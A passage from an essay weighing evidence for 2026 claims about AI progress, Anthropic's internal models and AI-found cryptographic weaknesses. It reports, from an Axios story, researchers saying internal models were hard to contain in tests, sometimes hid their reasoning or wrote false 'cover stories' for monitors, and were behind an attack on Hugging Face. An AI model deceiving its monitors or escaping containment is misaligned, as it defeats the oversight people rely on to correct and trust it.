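A third estimate uses figures from Anthropic's system card for its next model, Opus 4.7. The card placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. The trend would have risen 2.3 points in those two months, so if Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, Mythos Preview scored 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.6, which is about seven months of progress at the old rate.

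The jump was therefore large on any of these calculations, but a rate based on one new model depends heavily on its release date. If Anthropic had announced the model two months later, the same gain would have taken four months instead of two, and the apparent speed would have halved. Anthropic also produced the scores itself, partly with private benchmarks. According to the essay, the writer Ramez Naam tried to convert the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result, but the essay's author had not verified the conversion and thought it might contain errors.

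Many people wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and attributed those gains to human research. It admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information. The jump also did not require an implausible amount of computing power. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had guessed that the training run used around 10²⁷ FLOP, which the essay notes would have been roughly in line with the long-term trend for leading models.

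If progress had permanently become four times as fast, later models should also have scored well above the old trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above it, less than a month ahead of schedule. Mythos Preview therefore looked like an exception, and the essay's author thought it probably was one. But Opus 4.7 was a weak test, because leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models, which a model from the smaller Opus line would not necessarily match. There had also been little time to use Mythos Preview in building Opus 4.7.

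Later scores are a better test, and they show that the fourfold pace did not last. At 67.4 points a year, the rate of Anthropic's steeper line, the index would have risen 28 points between June and November. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points in that time, and even its best internal model in November was 16.4 points above the public model of June.

A more modest version of the argument has held up well. The essay also reported that if the steeper line starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. That is a factor of 1.86, almost the same as the 1.9 that METR calculated that autumn. The acceleration was real, though the largest figure overestimated it by more than double, and a reader who dismissed Mythos Preview as a one-off would have missed it.

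### Staff who think their models are too dangerous

In Mills's Axios report of November 24, 2026, more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

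This report contains at least three claims, and each needs different evidence. The claim about opinion is that "many" staff think release would be unsafe. The claim about ability is the sources' statement that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones. The claim about conduct comes from researchers, who said that internal models were hard or even impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

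The opinion claim has good but limited support. It comes from two dozen people rather than one disgruntled employee, and those who still work at the companies risk their jobs by talking to a reporter. Any who own shares in Anthropic would also lose money if fears about its models lowered the share price. But the companies employ thousands of people, and the most worried have the most reason to talk to the press. No published survey shows whether "many" means 5% of staff or 50%.

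Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic contradicted the report in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training, and that the hardest safety work was still to come. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security, which may be the delay Amodei announced six days later.

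The report also describes achievements that outsiders can check. According to Mills, Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. These examples show that some internal models were very capable and that some behaved badly, but not how far ahead they were.

OpenAI had published the loss of its best internal model two days before the report, and Anthropic published its own figures ten days after it. These figures suggest the internal models were roughly two to five months ahead. "Far more powerful" fairly describes such a lead when progress is rapid, though a reader could easily imagine a bigger one. Mills also writes that the internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, which is easy to miss under a headline about models "too powerful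 to ever release".

The usual delay is at most about six months, so the public should have models as capable as those of November 2026 by the end of May 2027. If neither company has released one by then, and a chip shortage or government order does not explain it, the report will look more like an accurate warning of a lasting change. But a release would not prove the staff wrong. Some told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which would mean releasing the models despite the danger. Only tests of the models' behavior, preferably by outsiders, can show whether that fear was justified.

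### The weaknesses in cryptography

Rumours that AI companies could break encryption had been circulating since October 2026. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that the companies had cryptographic "bombshells". Aaronson cited several reliable sources, but he had not seen the work and was much less sure what the bombshells were. Two days later he wrote that the one result he had specific information about would not endanger any system in use.

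People who repeated the rumour meant different things by "breaking" encryption. Some thought a model had proved that P = NP, which would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. A method that mathematicians class as quick can still take far too long to run.

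America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft page on a little-known site, handled this well. It chose one claim, that somebody had broken RSA, a system that protects much of online banking and shopping, and defined four ratings in advance:

| Rating | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Low | Rumour only |
| Mixed | A published method or a company's statement that nobody independent has checked |
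| Credible | A method that outside cryptographers have checked, or a repeatable demonstration on a non-trivial key |
| Confirmed | Real-size RSA keys broken in a way that others can repeat |

On November 28 the page rated the claim "low" and listed what would change that rating, including an official warning or the solution of one of the unsolved RSA challenge numbers. More commentary would not change it, even from well-known people.

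The first disclosure, on November 30, was that Anthropic's unreleased models had found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The result did not concern RSA, but some of the new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers depend on these lattice problems being hard. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the method was apparently too slow to be practical even on a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built. Outside cryptographers also considered the result real but theoretical, according to *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026).

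Charles Hoskinson, a cryptographer whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known about the result before it was public. A hash is a string of characters that anyone can compute from the title but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. Once the title was public, anyone could check that its hash matched the one he had posted. As Aaronson recounts, someone then used AI models to guess titles until one produced the right hash. Adding a long random number to the title before hashing it would have prevented this. Companies could use the same technique to record what they have found and when, without revealing it until later.

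Many people assumed that the lattice paper explained the rumours. Two days later, the NSA announced that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. On December 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that this was separate from the paper. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published the joint statement, which named the two companies as the discoverers.

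Both companies had first-hand knowledge, but they also had something to gain. Announcing that their models can find flaws in the internet's cryptography makes the models look powerful. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the companies also used the statement to argue against restrictions on such research by American companies. But they had already reported the weaknesses to the government, whose cryptographers could have exposed a false claim.

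The British confirmation is valuable because the agency has its own expertise and no AI model to sell. But it is not fully independent, because the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Whitehouse. He did not say whether British staff had checked the mathematics themselves. The companies' separate discoveries are further evidence that the weaknesses are real, though outsiders have only the companies' own statements as evidence that they worked separately.

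Nobody outside this circle can check the finding, because the companies are withholding their methods. They were more open in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify, because anyone could run the code for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the secret key. The AES result was only a faster attack, so experts had to check the reasoning. Even a computer-checked proof would not have been enough, because someone would still have had to check that it proved the right statement.

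A company with a complete break could demonstrate it without revealing the method, for example by publishing the factors of an RSA challenge number. A weakness that makes an attack slightly easier but still infeasible can't be demonstrated this way. Johnson points out that neither the companies nor the US government had revealed which standards are affected, or whether the discoveries break or only weaken them. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times has reported that RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, is not broken.

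The best public clue to how serious the weaknesses are is how the people who know the details behave. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up too. Such expensive steps suggest that the finding is not trivial. But Britain's agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for organisations to move their most important systems, and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. If officials thought someone could soon read ordinary bank traffic, they would presumably have shortened that deadline.

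The claim is feasible, since a small team with a strong model could find such a weakness without a huge computer cluster. The timing was also not unusual. The companies made the discoveries "in recent months" but are keeping the exact dates secret.

A deadline for this claim should test how serious the weaknesses are, because there is now more than rumour to show that they exist. The details may stay secret for years while organisations replace their systems. But if nobody has demonstrated a practical attack by the end of June 2027 and official deadlines have not changed, a reader should stop believing that the companies had broken the internet's encryption.

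### Believing too little and believing too much

If a company would make a boast whether or not it was true, the boast has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no reason to consider the claim false. It would therefore have been a mistake to dismiss the rumours about cryptography because AI companies profit from looking powerful. A sceptic should have ignored the companies' publicity and waited for evidence from someone else, which arrived when the NSA and its British counterpart spoke. People who dismissed Q* as trivial made a similar mistake, because they let a silly claim about humanity distract them from a real advance in reasoning.

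Other people overestimated the lead. The day after Axios reported on employees' fears, Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter post *AI* that staff at the AI companies already had models the public might not get for another one or two years. Axios had not reported a lead of that length. At the recent pace of Anthropic's public models, a lead of one to two years would be about 23 to 46 points on the company's index. Nine days after the post, Anthropic revealed that its best internal model was 6.9 points ahead.

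Parekh's post also shows that staff can use a model much more than a subscriber can, even when both have the same model. One research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, ten times as many as a customer could get in that time from a $200 monthly plan. Those tokens would cost about $1,250 at the list price of the best public models. Staff may therefore see more impressive results partly because they can afford to let a model work for longer, and customers could close some of that gap by paying for more tokens, without waiting for a new release.

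News coverage of the cryptographic discoveries exaggerated them in much the same way. The NSA had said only that they "impact the security" of some systems. The headline of Tangermann (2026) was *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, although the article acknowledged that no company had announced a completed break. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that Bitcoin had by then plunged and cybersecurity shares had soared as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. An unnamed US official reassured people that they did not have to hoard food.

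America 2.0's "low" rating on November 28 was a reasonable answer to whether anyone had broken RSA. But the companies had probably found their weaknesses by then, so a reader who took the rating to mean that they were hiding nothing about cryptography would have been wrong.
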